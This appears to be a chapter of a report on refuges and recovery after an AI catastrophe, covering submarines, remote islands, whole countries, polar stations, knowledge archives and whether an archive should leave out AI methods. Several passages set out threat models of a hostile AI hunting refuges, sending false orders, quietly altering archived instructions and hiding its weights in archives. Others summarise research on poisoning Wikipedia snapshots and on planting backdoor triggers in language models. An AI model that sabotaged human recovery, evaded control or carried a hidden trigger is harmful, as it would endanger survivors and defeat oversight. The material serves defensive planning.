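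In the third step, engineers would strip the weapons from a retired submarine and fill the space with food. An international crew would run it, perhaps under the United Nations flag. Turchin and Green suggest painting it yellow and having it constantly emit a sound signal so that no navy mistakes it for a warship. The crew could switch the signal off in an emergency, but an AI with access to naval sensors would already know where the submarine had been.

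The cost estimates in Turchin and Green's paper are rough and somewhat inconsistent. Its $2 billion for a new refuge submarine looks too low, because it gives $6 billion for each of the US Navy's next missile submarines, the Columbia class. The navy now expects to pay about $10 billion each, which matches the paper's figure of $100 billion for ten boats. Turchin and Green recommend only the early steps, since the later ones would take decades and could draw money away from work on safe AI.

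### Would the food last five years?

Turchin and Green's main example is the American Ohio class. They count all 18 boats as ballistic missile submarines, but the navy converted four to carry cruise missiles in the 2000s, leaving 14 with ballistic missiles.

An Ohio boat has a crew of 155 and room for 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. If supplies of the same weight replaced the missiles and each person used 5 kg a day, they would last

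24 × 59,000 kg ÷ (155 × 5 kg) ≈ 1,827 days

or five years. The sum is correct, but it assumes that food is as dense as a missile. A Trident II missile is about 13.5 metres long and 2.1 metres across, so 24 of them take up roughly 1,130 cubic metres. That much space would hold about 850 tonnes of rice, and at 5 kg a day the supplies would last about three years. Eating less than 5 kg a day would stretch them, and the paper suggests that 2 to 3 kg might be enough.

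A smaller change might be possible without giving up any missiles. Until the New START treaty expired in February 2026, the United States kept four of the 24 tubes on each boat out of use to stay within the treaty's limits. Food packed into four tubes would feed the crew for about six months.

Turchin and Green estimate that a submarine could last at most five years without an overhaul in port, but the longest patrols have been much shorter. They put the longest known time underwater at three months, though a British missile submarine returned to Scotland in March 2025 after 204 days at sea. Food limits a patrol first. After that, barnacles and corrosion damage the hull, and parts fail that only a dockyard can replace. These limits may be why Turchin and Green's table gives a rebuilt boat only six months.

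It also says that submarines usually remove carbon dioxide with chemicals that cannot be reused. This is too pessimistic, because American nuclear submarines normally use a liquid that absorbs the gas, releases it when heated and can then be reused. The crew would still need to top up the liquid and repair the machines.

Turchin and Green propose keeping the submarine still in deep water near its port to reduce wear, storing supplies on the seabed, and carrying metal 3D printers to make spare parts.

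If the crew were the only survivors, they would look for a harbour, use the reactor to power a settlement and begin having children. The paper projects a population of several thousand after a century and a million after nearly three centuries. Growing from 155 people to a million in 300 years requires an annual growth rate of 2.9 per cent, about the same as in the fastest-growing countries today, which have modern medicine. Hanson, who estimates much slower growth, assumes that the survivors lose their technology.

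### Will the oceans keep hiding submarines?

Radio waves and light travel only a short way through seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Modern missile submarines are very quiet. In February 2009 a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew detecting the other.

Some analysts expect the oceans to become "transparent", meaning that navies could track submarines anywhere. Cheap underwater drones could carry sensors into places that warships rarely visit, satellites could look for faint traces at the surface, and AI could pick out a submarine's sound from noisy recordings. In 2025 Britain announced Atlantic Bastion, a planned network of drones, ships and aircraft that would use AI to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. Australia ordered dozens of Ghost Shark underwater drones that year.

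Sceptics reply that better computing cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor. Sound bends between layers of warm and cold water, leaving areas where a submarine is hard to hear. Submarines are also becoming quieter, and navies could use decoys or deliberate noise to mislead the software.

A formula from the US Navy's search research in the Second World War shows why the number of drones matters so much. If drones search at random, the chance of finding a submarine is

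P = 1 − e^(−2RvNt/A)

R is the distance at which a drone can detect the submarine, v is the drone's speed, N is the number of drones, t is the search time and A is the area. The real detection ranges are secret, so this example assumes that each drone can detect a submarine up to 2 km away and moves at 10 km an hour. If 100 drones searched all 361 million square kilometres of ocean for a year, they would have about a 9 per cent chance of finding a particular submarine. The chance would rise to 62 per cent with 1,000 drones, and 10,000 drones would almost certainly find it.

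A submarine is well hidden from an AI that has seized today's navies, but not from one with its own factories. The factories in *AI 2027* would only have to divert a small fraction of their robots to searching the sea.

By the same formula, a boat waiting near a port would be easier to find. If an AI knew that the boat was within 80 km of its base, ten drones would find it in about two days on average. Staying still would save the engines but lose most of the protection that the ocean gives.

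### Radio orders and ports

A submerged submarine receives short coded messages from a few large transmitters on shore and from relay aircraft. It can listen without revealing its position, but it might be detected if it transmits. An AI in control of the transmitters could order the boat to surface or return to port. Codes protect the crew against false orders from an outsider, but not necessarily from an AI inside the command system that issues the codes.

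Paper instructions could help submarine crews after a loss of control. Every new British prime minister writes by hand to the commander of each missile submarine, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and the letter stays in a safe on board. A similar letter could tell the crew to ignore radio orders until they had spoken to someone in person. But a crew that trusts no messages cannot learn by radio that the danger has passed, so someone would have to go ashore and look.

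A submarine used as a refuge eventually needs a port. American missile submarines have two home bases, in Georgia and Washington State, and an AI could watch both. Turchin and Green suggest a port island for each submarine, which would solve this problem if the islands had no links to the rest of the navy.

An armed missile submarine might also attract an attack. Its missiles could destroy the data centres and power stations that an AI relies on, so a hostile AI would have good reason to hunt it from the start. The two cheapest steps in the proposal would not remove this risk, because they leave the missiles on board.

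Turchin and Green expect refuge submarines to help if malicious software turns robots and drones against people, because the boats could wait in remote waters until the robots ran out of energy and spare parts. This scenario suits submarines best, particularly if the robots fail within a few years. Submarines could also protect people from an engineered pandemic if the crew boarded before the release. If people ordered a power shutdown, the crews would be a tiny share of the survivors, though their reactors might supply a harbour with electricity.

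The paper classes a malicious superintelligence as always overkill, meaning that it would kill even the people in refuges. For other catastrophes, it disputes Beckstead's pessimism about refuges by using asteroids as a comparison. Impacts by 10 km asteroids are about 30 times rarer than impacts by 1 km asteroids, and impacts by 100 km asteroids are 30 times rarer again. If submarines helped only with the middle size, about 97 per cent of impacts would be too small to need them, 3 per cent would be in the useful range and 0.1 per cent would kill everyone. This reasoning does not carry over to AI, because an AI that survives the first fight could keep building machines and become more destructive, unlike an asteroid after impact.

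### Remote islands

*Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Turchin and Green) describes an ideal island as several thousand kilometres from any large settlement, off the main shipping routes and without an airport. It should have a permanent population of 100 to 1,000, food, fresh water, energy, a harbour and a mountain for escaping tsunamis. It should be geologically stable, easy to defend and legally open to development.

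They favour Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. Its main island covers about 7,000 square kilometres, with mountains over 1,000 metres high and sheltered fjords. It is about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, and a return trip by ship takes 28 days. About 45 people live there at a scientific station.

Kerguelen does not meet several of Turchin and Green's own criteria. Its population is less than half their minimum, and the residents are staff on temporary postings. It is also a nature reserve. It has no large trees, so survivors could be stuck without timber for ships, and they suggest bringing seedlings. They also warn that birds could carry disease to islands, and bird flu did reach Kerguelen in late 2024, killing elephant seals.

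Without a supply ship, fish, seabirds and land animals could feed the station's 45 residents for a long time, but medicine would run out, and electricity and heating depend on imported fuel. Long-term survival on an island seems possible only with skills like those of the Inuit or Polynesians, which most research staff do not have. Easter Island, one of the 15 places that Turchin and Green compare, has a better record, having supported thousands of people for over a thousand years, but its airport makes it less isolated.

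Remote islands are known locations that can be searched. During the Second World War, Germany used some as hidden bases, and the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen to look for Germans. A hostile AI could search the islands with satellite images. Turchin and Green think it might ignore small groups that posed no immediate threat, but add that its view of the risk might change over time.

Small islands are suitable refuges if the AI cannot replace its robots, because short-range drones could not cross thousands of kilometres of ocean, or if the AI is in control but ignores remote groups. Islanders might survive either scenario without preparation, but storing seeds, books and data on the best islands, which is Turchin and Green's cheapest suggestion, might give them a better chance of rebuilding.

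### Whole countries as refuges

A larger island can keep hospitals, universities and factories running. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared 20 island states, each with more than 250,000 people. According to IFLScience, Australia scored 0.71 out of 1, New Zealand 0.68 and Iceland 0.64, and none of the others reached 0.5. Iceland's main weakness was its limited food production.

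A follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, used 14 measures and kept the top three in the same order, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58. Newswise lists education, military capability and health security among the measures, and reports that Japan and Cuba came next. The scores depend on the choice of measures, and they describe a country's readiness for a pandemic, not its ability to keep an AI out of its networks.

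In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, cyberattacks and other disasters, and found that no country is resilient to all of these hazards. Australia did best across the widest range, but would still need trade. The review did not include AI as a hazard, although a loss of control could involve several of the hazards it covered.

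The review's findings on lost infrastructure apply most directly if people shut infrastructure down to contain an AI. Countries cope better when farmers use little fertiliser, when local resources such as wood are plentiful and when engineers can run the power grid by hand. Ukraine returned its grid to manual control after Russian cyberattacks, which the most modern grids may not allow. The review suggests Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland and Uruguay as good compromises for this kind of disaster, so a suitable country does not have to be an island. It notes that some of these suggestions are the reviewers' own inferences.

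COVID-19 was a real test of national isolation. Jehn and colleagues report that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) examines two places that are not islands, China and Western Australia. By 18 January 2022, China had 9 officially reported cases per 100,000 people, compared with 19,553 in the United States. Outside estimates for China were much higher, at 1,358, but still far below the US figure. Western Australia had 49 reported cases per 100,000, compared with 8,011 in New South Wales.

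China is authoritarian, has 1.4 billion people and borders 14 countries, while Western Australia is a democratic state of 2.7 million people, separated by desert from most of Australia's population. Both had centralised governments that were able and determined to close their borders. The virus spread first in China, and the country's recovery shows that a refuge can recover from an early outbreak if it can find and isolate cases.

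Baum and Adams distinguish closed refuges, which allow no contact with the outside, from open ones, which allow some. An open refuge has a higher risk of infection but can trade with other survivors and help them. *Pandemic Refuges* argues that a large, ordinary country may therefore do more for recovery than a bunker, and that China alone could keep civilisation going.

The refuges in China and Western Australia eventually ended. *Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19* reports that Western Australia closed its border on 6 April 2020 and kept it closed for 697 days. GCRI, Baum's research institute, noted that while his paper was in peer review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia decided to reopen. The closures lasted long enough for vaccines to arrive, but an engineered pandemic might not allow that much time.

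An AI could also make such closures much harder. Western Australia closed its border more than six weeks after its first COVID-19 case, and testing still helped it stop the spread. A pathogen designed to spread unnoticed would not allow such a delay, and an AI could alter test results or border-crossing records. A country is also impossible to hide, and its power stations and factories would make it an obvious target for an AI that wanted control of industry.

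Island states and other well-governed countries are therefore most useful in a pandemic without a follow-up attack, or in a shutdown that leaves them able to feed themselves. They could then help other countries recover, and would have far more people and equipment to do so than any purpose-built refuge.

### Polar stations

Antarctica's inland stations already practise long isolation every year, because extreme cold and darkness stop flights for most of the winter.

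| Station | Run by | Winter crew | Usual time without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amundsen–Scott, at the South Pole | United States | About 40 | 8 months |
| Concordia | France and Italy | 12 to 15 | 9 months |
| Vostok | Russia | About 15 | 8 months or more |
| McMurdo, on the coast | United States | 150 to 200 | Few winter flights, one main supply voyage a year |
| Halley VI | Britain | None since 2017 | Instruments run automatically in winter |

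Fuel limits how long the South Pole station can run normally. Its tanks hold about 1.7 million litres. If the generators supply 600 kilowatts and use 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, they burn about 3,900 litres a day, so full tanks would last 14 months. Cutting power to a fifth by switching off the telescopes and living in a few rooms would make the fuel last six years. Food would run out long before then, because the crew can grow only a few vegetables.

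People have survived in the Antarctic with much less. In April 1982 a fire destroyed the generators at Vostok station and killed one man. The others lived for more than seven months with improvised stoves until aircraft could reach them. On the coast, 22 members of Ernest Shackleton's expedition spent four and a half months on Elephant Island in 1916, eating mostly seals and penguins. There is nothing to hunt at an inland station. The South Pole crew would have to drive about 1,600 km to McMurdo, and would then need a ship or plane from outside.

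Polar stations are very hard to hide. The Antarctic Treaty requires countries to tell one another about their stations and lets them inspect each other's at any time. A heated building would also stand out against the winter ice in thermal images. But few drones can fly thousands of kilometres in extreme cold, so a station could be safe for some time from an AI with limited machinery.

An AI might be able to disable a polar station without a drone, because stations connect to the outside world by satellite. If the generators stopped during the Antarctic winter, the crew could not leave. In 2003, hackers in Romania broke into the South Pole station's computers. The FBI said these computers controlled life support, though later reporting cast doubt on this. Polar crews would need heating and power controls that are physically disconnected from outside networks, and practice in running these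 systems by hand.

An isolated winter crew would be very well protected from a natural pandemic. Antarctica had no known COVID-19 cases until December 2020, when 36 people at a Chilean base tested positive. The South Pole is closed to visitors for about eight months of the year, so there is about a two-in-three chance that it would be closed when a natural outbreak began. But an AI could time the release of a slow-acting pathogen for the southern summer, when new staff arrive.

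A polar station would be of little use for recovery after a power shutdown, because it relies on supplies from the countries affected by the shutdown. It suits a short emergency that begins in winter and ends before the stores run out. Planners could improve its chances at modest cost by storing a second winter's food and fuel there, together with paper manuals and hand tools.

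## Storing technical knowledge for survivors

Paper manuals would be useful in many places besides polar stations. After a shutdown of power or networks, most people would be alive but unable to reach the websites, software and suppliers they normally rely on. They would immediately need instructions for tasks such as running a waterworks by hand. After an engineered pandemic that left a few scattered groups, the survivors' grandchildren might need instructions for making steel.

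These two needs call for different archives. In a shutdown, the instructions must be nearby and usable within days, and ordinary paper would last long enough. Readers centuries from now need a medium that survives neglect. Most well-known archives are for those distant readers, although stored knowledge would help more people in a shutdown than in any other kind of loss of control.

An archive works only if six steps succeed. Its makers must choose useful content, put it on a lasting medium and keep it somewhere safe. Survivors must then find it, read it and practise until they can do what it describes. If each step independently had an 80 per cent chance of success, all six would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

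### Choosing the content

Finding the right information is now a bigger problem than storing it. In *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022) proposed a data store on the Moon and estimated that 30 million books would take up 60 terabytes and 84.5 million journal articles another 84.5 terabytes. All of this would fit on 73 of Microsoft's glass storage plates. But a survivor trying to fix a pump would have to find the useful page among more than 100 million documents.

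The Arctic World Archive, in a former coal mine in Svalbard, Norway, lets depositors choose what to store. Its founders told Antena3.ro in *35 de țări și-au trimis memoria în Arctica* (2026) that no committee ranks what deserves to survive. The archive therefore holds Vatican manuscripts, national records and satellite images, which preserve heritage but would not help anyone restart a factory.

The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking, asked its members and invited experts which books they would want if they had to sustain or rebuild civilisation. It planned a library of about 3,500 books, called the Manual for Civilization. The list mixes engineering and farming with history and science fiction.

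Ezell and colleagues warn that any selection reflects the biases of the people who make it. They also recommend recording technical processes that nobody has yet written down, which would take much more work than copying existing databases. Archivists must also decide whether to leave out how to build advanced AI, which is covered in the next section.

### Media and reading equipment

| Archive | Medium | Claimed lifetime | Size | Content | What a reader needs |
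|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic World Archive | Photographic film | 500 to 2,000 years, depending on the source | Over 130 deposits | Records, manuscripts, art, science | A magnifier for page images; a camera, computer and decoding software for the rest |
| GitHub's Arctic Code Vault, inside the same mine | The same film | 1,000 years | 21 terabytes | Public software, Wikipedia's text, a guide to technology | The same |
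| Memory of Mankind, in an Austrian salt mine | Ceramic tablets | Up to a million years | Up to millions of characters on a tablet | Contributors' texts and pictures | Eyes or a magnifier |
| Manual for Civilization | Printed books | None claimed | About 3,500 books planned | Practical and cultural works | Eyes |
| Offline Wikipedia | Phone, laptop or memory card | Years to decades | About 100 gigabytes in English with pictures | General reference | A working device and electricity |
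| Microsoft's glass | Borosilicate plates | At least 10,000 years | 2 terabytes a plate | Demonstrations only | A microscope, camera and machine-learning software |

The software-hosting company GitHub copied every active public project on its site on 2 February 2020. GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* reports that the copy fills 186 reels of film, mostly covered in QR codes (square patterns of dots that a camera can read). According to Piql, the Norwegian company that makes the film, a reader must study the instructions, build decoding software, photograph the frames and decode them to recover a file. The reader also needs a rig to turn and photograph the film. Only survivors who already had computers, electricity and programmers could recover files this way.

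Film can also hold pages that people can read by eye. Each GitHub reel has a readable guide in five languages. The company later added the Tech Tree, a mostly human-readable set of works on computers and the technologies they depend on, as GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes. These pages are more valuable for recovery than the 21 terabytes of code.

Microsoft's glass storage should far outlast film but is among the hardest media to read. A laser writes data as tiny marks in hundreds of layers inside a plate 2 mm thick. In February 2026 the company's researchers described a version that uses borosilicate, the glass in oven doors, instead of costly fused silica. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology*, the new reader needs one camera instead of three or four. Black (2026) reported in *Project Silica*, a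 talk for the Library of Congress, that the cheaper glass holds 2 terabytes a plate, compared with 4.8 for fused silica.

The lifetime of 10,000 years is an extrapolation. Researchers heat the glass, measure how fast the marks change and calculate the rate at room temperature from the Arrhenius equation:

rate = A·e^(−E/kT)

T is the absolute temperature, E is the energy needed to start the change, and A and k are constants. The method assumes that the same process causes the damage at both temperatures, and it does not account for damage from dropping a plate.

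Writing data to glass is slow. TechRadar's *Microsoft's latest glass storage breakthrough promises to hold data for 10,000 years* reports that filling a 4.8-terabyte plate takes more than 18 days. At that speed, one machine would need about a year and a half to write the books and articles in the Moon proposal. Microsoft ended the research project in 2025, and Black said that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

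Offline copies of Wikipedia are already practical. Kiwix, a free program, lets a phone or laptop search the whole encyclopaedia without an internet connection. But hard disks and tapes degrade after a few years or decades, so someone must keep copying the file to new equipment. A town preparing for a shutdown could reasonably do this, but an abandoned archive would have no one to do it.

### A place and a way to be found

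Svalbard is cold, remote and demilitarised by treaty. GitHub's reels lie 250 metres inside a mountain there, and the company expects the warming climate to thaw only the outermost few metres of the frozen ground. But survivors elsewhere would need a ship or an aircraft to reach the reels.

GitHub doubts "whether anyone will know or care enough" to consult the film. It put the reels in a decorated steel vault weighing 1,400 kg so that people who did not understand the contents would at least see that they mattered. It also placed a smaller selection of reels in libraries on three continents. Memory of Mankind gives its contributors small ceramic tokens marked with the archive's location, hoping that some will survive in many countries.

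Unlike a refuge, which benefits from secrecy, an archive is useless if nobody knows about it. It can be public because it holds no people or weapons and is cheap to copy. If each copy had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving and reaching someone who needed it, 500 independent copies would give a 99 per cent chance that at least one did. Printing 10,000 copies of a manual at an assumed $30 each would cost $300,000. In a shutdown, those manuals would probably be more useful than another vault in the Arctic.

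### The seeds from Aleppo

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault is the best example of a recovery cache in use. It opened in 2008 to hold spare copies of the collections in the world's genebanks, the institutes that preserve crop varieties. It passed 1.4 million samples in June 2026 (Xinhua, *Svalbard Seed Vault stores over 1.4 mln seed samples*, 2026). In October, Ukraine added 773 more, its first deposit since Russia's invasion in 2022 (Xinhua, *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022*, 2026).

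One of the first depositors was ICARDA, an international centre for farming in dry regions, whose genebank just outside Aleppo, Syria, held 141,052 samples of barley, wheat, lentils and other crops. When most of the staff left during the war in 2012, a few Syrian employees stayed and sent another 14,363 samples to the vault over two years. Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020) reports that 83 per cent of the collection reached Svalbard. Other copies were in Turkey and elsewhere, and only 1,657 samples were permanently lost.

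ICARDA took back all 116,476 seed samples it had deposited, withdrawing 38,073 in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and 24,049 in 2019. Its scientists grew them in Lebanon and Morocco and had returned fresh seed from 42,729 samples to the vault by August 2019. By then, no other genebank had needed to make a withdrawal.

ICARDA has grown more than 30,000 samples a year since 2016 to rebuild its seed collection, and Crop Trust expects the work to last until at least 2030. Besides the seeds, rebuilding required suitable land, trained staff, money and scheduled flights from Svalbard through Oslo to Beirut and Rabat. The war had ruined one institute, but the rest of the world still functioned. After a global collapse, there might be nobody able to collect the boxes.

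Each sample is also small, typically about 500 seeds. If one wheat seed yields 30, three harvests turn 500 seeds into 13.5 million, enough to sow three or four hectares. Survivors would have to eat something else for those three seasons. Sacks of ordinary local seed stored in many towns would feed people sooner.

### What written instructions miss

*The Knowledge* (2014), by the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, is a guide to rebuilding technology after a pandemic that kills most people but leaves buildings and goods behind. Survivors live off the remains while they relearn farming, then make lime, soap, charcoal, glass and iron. Because later generations know what is possible, they can skip stages that took their ancestors centuries. No single volume could hold every industrial process, so Dartnell gives basic principles and ends with the scientific method, which would let survivors work out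 the rest.

That approach leaves a lot to trial and error, because much of any craft is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. Although the builders were trained physicists with modern equipment, none succeeded from published articles alone. Every team that got a laser working had been in contact with people who had already done so.

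Sometimes even the experts don't know what makes a process work. American nuclear warheads contain a secret material called Fogbank, which a plant in Tennessee stopped making in 1989. When the government needed more about a decade later, it had few records, and almost all the specialists had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product did not match the old one. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they eventually found that the process had depended on an impurity in an original ingredient, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers had not known it mattered. Congress's auditors reported that the problems cost $69 million and caused a year's delay.

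Even the best worker at the old plant would have left the impurity out of a manual. The engineers could solve the problem because they had earlier material for comparison and some of the best laboratories in the world. Survivors would not have those laboratories, and they would have nothing to compare their work with unless the cache held samples of finished products, such as a good bearing or a piece of correctly hardened steel, alongside the instructions.

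Archivists can find other gaps in a manual before a disaster by having people who have never done the job follow a draft without help. They could then rewrite every step where those people fail. Even a tested manual would work best for people who had already practised, which is the purpose of training a reserve.

### Modelling collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, modelled how a civilisation might collapse and recover over 1,000 years. It starts with a stock of resources, R₀, and uses up δ each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. After a pause of r_d years, it begins again with a fraction r_f of the original stock, so without further disasters it stays active for

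r_f × R₀ ÷ δ years

One of the ten scenarios has R₀ = 800, δ = 1.3, a pause of 70 years and no random disasters. With a recovery fraction of 0.10, each active period after the first collapse lasts about 62 years, which is shorter than the pause. It lasts 215 years at the scenario's standard value of 0.35 and 369 years at 0.60, where the second collapse falls outside the 1,000-year window.

Blanco and colleagues varied the inputs one at a time. In most scenarios, the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use had the largest effects. They suggest raising the fraction with "recovery kits", collections of essential knowledge of the kind Dartnell describes, and with stores such as the seed vault.

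The model provides only weak evidence that archives work. Its recovery fraction is a share of resources, and the link to stored knowledge is the researchers' interpretation. They chose the values to fit their scenarios rather than measuring them. A separate parameter for how much technology survives a collapse had almost no effect on the results, because the model counts a civilisation as active whenever it has resources, however little it knows. The model includes misaligned AI only as a possible cause of its random disasters, and the AI never interferes with recovery.

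Blanco and colleagues more usefully warn that survivors might not know a store exists, or might find it and not understand it. They treat this as a longer pause before recovery. In the same scenario, halving the pause to 35 years would keep the civilisation active for 86 per cent of each later cycle, compared with 75 per cent at the standard values. Raising the recovery fraction to 0.60 would give 84 per cent. Teaching people where a store is and how to use it could therefore matter as much as filling it.

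### Could an AI corrupt an archive?

An AI trying to prevent recovery could change a few digital instructions, such as a drug dose or the safe pressure of a boiler, before people sealed them away. Burning books would be harder, and the AI would have little reason to do it, since copies sit in millions of homes and readers would need years to turn them into a threat. The Arctic archive's founders stress that nobody can hack or alter film once it is in the mine, but the film would also preserve any false instructions already recorded on it.

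In 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could tamper with published copies of Wikipedia. The copies are made on a predictable schedule, so the attacker can edit an article just before the copying program reaches it, leaving volunteers no time to undo the change. The team estimated that false edits could end up in 6.5 per cent of articles if nobody took precautions. Their concern was text used to train AI models, but anyone who archives Wikipedia at a predictable time has the same weakness. The lunar proposal would be more vulnerable, because its store would take in a continuous stream of updates from Earth.

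Altering manuals would also be risky for the AI, because developers might shut it down if an editor traced a pattern of errors to it. A system confident of winning would have no need to alter them, so the danger comes mainly from one that expects people to fight back.

Archivists have several defences:

- **Early copies.** GitHub's snapshot of February 2020 predates any AI system able to rewrite technical literature unnoticed. Old textbooks are safer still, though they lack recent medicine. An old core with a small, carefully checked supplement would cover most needs.
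- **Print.** An AI cannot change ink that is already on paper. Separate owners can compare their copies, and a new edition that differs from an old one in a critical number deserves a second look.
- **Fingerprints.** A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Archivists can print the code and check it later. It reveals tampering after they made the code, but not before.
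- **Tests by people.** Engineers and doctors who do not rely on AI can check instructions against their own experience, and try them out.

Random checks can detect widespread tampering but are likely to miss a few precise changes. If 1 per cent of pages were false, a check of 300 random pages would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one page in 10,000 were false, the chance would be 3 per cent. Experts should therefore check every page where a mistake could kill someone.

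A software archive could also preserve part of the AI itself, because an AI that hid pieces of its weights on consumer devices, as Gruetzemacher fears, could hide them in the archive too. GitHub left most program files larger than 100 kilobytes out of its snapshot, but an AI could split a model into smaller files. Plain text and drawings on paper do not carry this risk.

### A small language model as a tutor

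A language model could make an archive much easier to use. Survivors could describe a fault in their own words and language and ask follow-up questions. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. It would add almost nothing to the cost of a cache that already had computers and solar panels.

Small models also state false things confidently. If, for illustration, one answer in 33 were wrong and survivors asked 50 questions where an error would be dangerous, the chance of at least one wrong answer would be 79 per cent. A community without a doctor or an engineer would struggle to tell which answer was wrong.

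Sabotage is harder to rule out in a model than in a book. An expert can read every page of a manual but cannot check a model's answer to every possible question. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Ordinary tests would miss such a trigger unless the testers happened to type it. The trigger in the study only made the models produce nonsense, and it is less clear whether a similar attack could plant subtle, harmful advice.

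An offline model has some advantages over an AI that people have lost control of. It cannot contact other systems, and its weights stay fixed. Planners could choose a model old enough that no AI is likely to have tampered with its training, and test it for years against known answers. Survivors could catch some errors by comparing answers from several stored models made by different companies, but not errors that come from training text the models share.

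The safest use of a stored AI model is as an index to printed manuals. The model would point survivors to a page, and they would follow the page even if the model contradicted it. If the model failed or people refused to switch it on, they would still have the books. With only the model, survivors would have no way to check its answers, at a time when they had good reason to distrust AI.

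## Should an archive leave out how to build advanced AI?

People who store knowledge for survivors of an AI catastrophe must decide whether to include methods for building AI. These methods are an information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2011 for true information that can cause harm when it spreads. Unlike survivors of an asteroid impact, who cannot cause another one, survivors of an AI catastrophe might use an archive to build another dangerous system.

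Whether to leave out this information matters only if people have regained control, because an AI that is still active already has it. An AI hidden on old devices would need working chips and electricity to return, and survivors could supply these without understanding machine learning.

### Five options

| Option | What it removes in practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Include everything | Nothing | Survivors get the methods without guidance |
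| Omit machine learning | Textbooks, papers and code on training AI models | The mathematics behind them remains |
| Omit chip fabrication as well | Also instructions for making processors and memory | Medical scanners, radios and factory controls need chips too |
| Include it with warnings | Nothing, and it adds an account of the dangers | Readers may ignore the warnings |
| Release it in stages | Some material, until a set date or condition | Someone must guard the sealed part and decide when to open it |

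Survivors would lose little at first if an archive left out machine learning, because they could run a waterworks or make steel without it. They would lose much more if it left out chip fabrication, though archivists could keep instructions for simple chips and omit those for advanced ones. The newest manufacturing methods are mostly trade secrets, so a public archive could not include most of them anyway.

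### The case for leaving it out

A society that has lost control of AI once has evidence that it could happen again. Its descendants may be poorer, with weaker governments and fewer experts. An archive with complete instructions for building advanced AI could let them build a dangerous system before they could manage it.

Leaving this knowledge out might give survivors time to rebuild courts, regulators and international agreements, and to work on how to keep AI under control, before anyone builds advanced AI again. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a collapse might itself cause a similar delay, holding back work on more capable AI for decades or centuries while basic theoretical research on safety continued. A commenter reasoned that this could happen because building powerful AI needs far more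 capital than studying its safety.

But the post takes the delay as a reason to print existing safety research, send "alignment backup kits" around the world and pay people small grants to store them securely. A strict rule against including machine learning would exclude much of this research, since a paper explaining why a training method produced a deceptive model has to describe the method.

### Why the subject is hard to remove

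Much of the mathematics of AI is also ordinary statistics. Doctors often estimate a patient's risk of disease with logistic regression:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)))

Here p is the probability of the disease, the x values are facts such as age and blood pressure, and the b values are weights that researchers fit to records of earlier patients. A simple neural network connects many such units in layers. Training adjusts all the weights using the chain rule, which students learn in a first calculus course.

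An archivist could remove every page on neural networks and still leave these ingredients in the medical and engineering books. If the archivist removed the ingredients too, survivors could not analyse a drug trial properly. But researchers needed decades to learn how to combine the ingredients at scale, so leaving out only the pages on neural networks would still delay later researchers somewhat.

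### What the Arctic vault already holds

Existing archives limit what a new policy could achieve. GitHub's *The Arctic Code Vault starts production* (2020) describes which software was stored on film in Svalbard. The film includes every public project that changed between 13 November 2019 and 2 February 2020, every project with at least one star (a user's mark of approval) that had changed during the previous year, and every project with at least 250 stars. The Arctic World Archive calls this selection "deliberately complete and democratic".

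These rules let in a lot of AI code. Boa (2020), a collection of software data at Iowa State University, lists 1,558 GitHub projects in machine learning and related fields, each with at least 80 stars. They include Keras and TensorFlow Models, two popular sets of tools and examples for building neural networks. The list dates from August 2020, so a few projects may be too recent for the vault. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The State of the ML-universe*, by Gonzalez, Zimmermann and Nagappan, the growth of AI software on GitHub accelerated sharply from 2017.

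The film almost certainly also holds Google's code for the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI's code for running GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Both projects had well over 250 stars by the time of the snapshot. GitHub later added the text of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions.

The snapshot lacks nearly all trained models, because GitHub excluded binary files larger than 100 kilobytes, and it lacks methods developed after early 2020. Leaving recent work out of a new archive could therefore still keep some knowledge from its readers, but a society that found the Arctic film and had the computers to decode it could still get the basic designs there.

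### Could people uninvent nuclear weapons?

Sociologists have studied a similar question about the atomic bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that weapons design depends on skills that are lost when the designers die. If people stopped designing bombs and trained no successors, later builders would have to reinvent much of the work. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie suggests that a break of about two generations might be enough for these skills to be lost.

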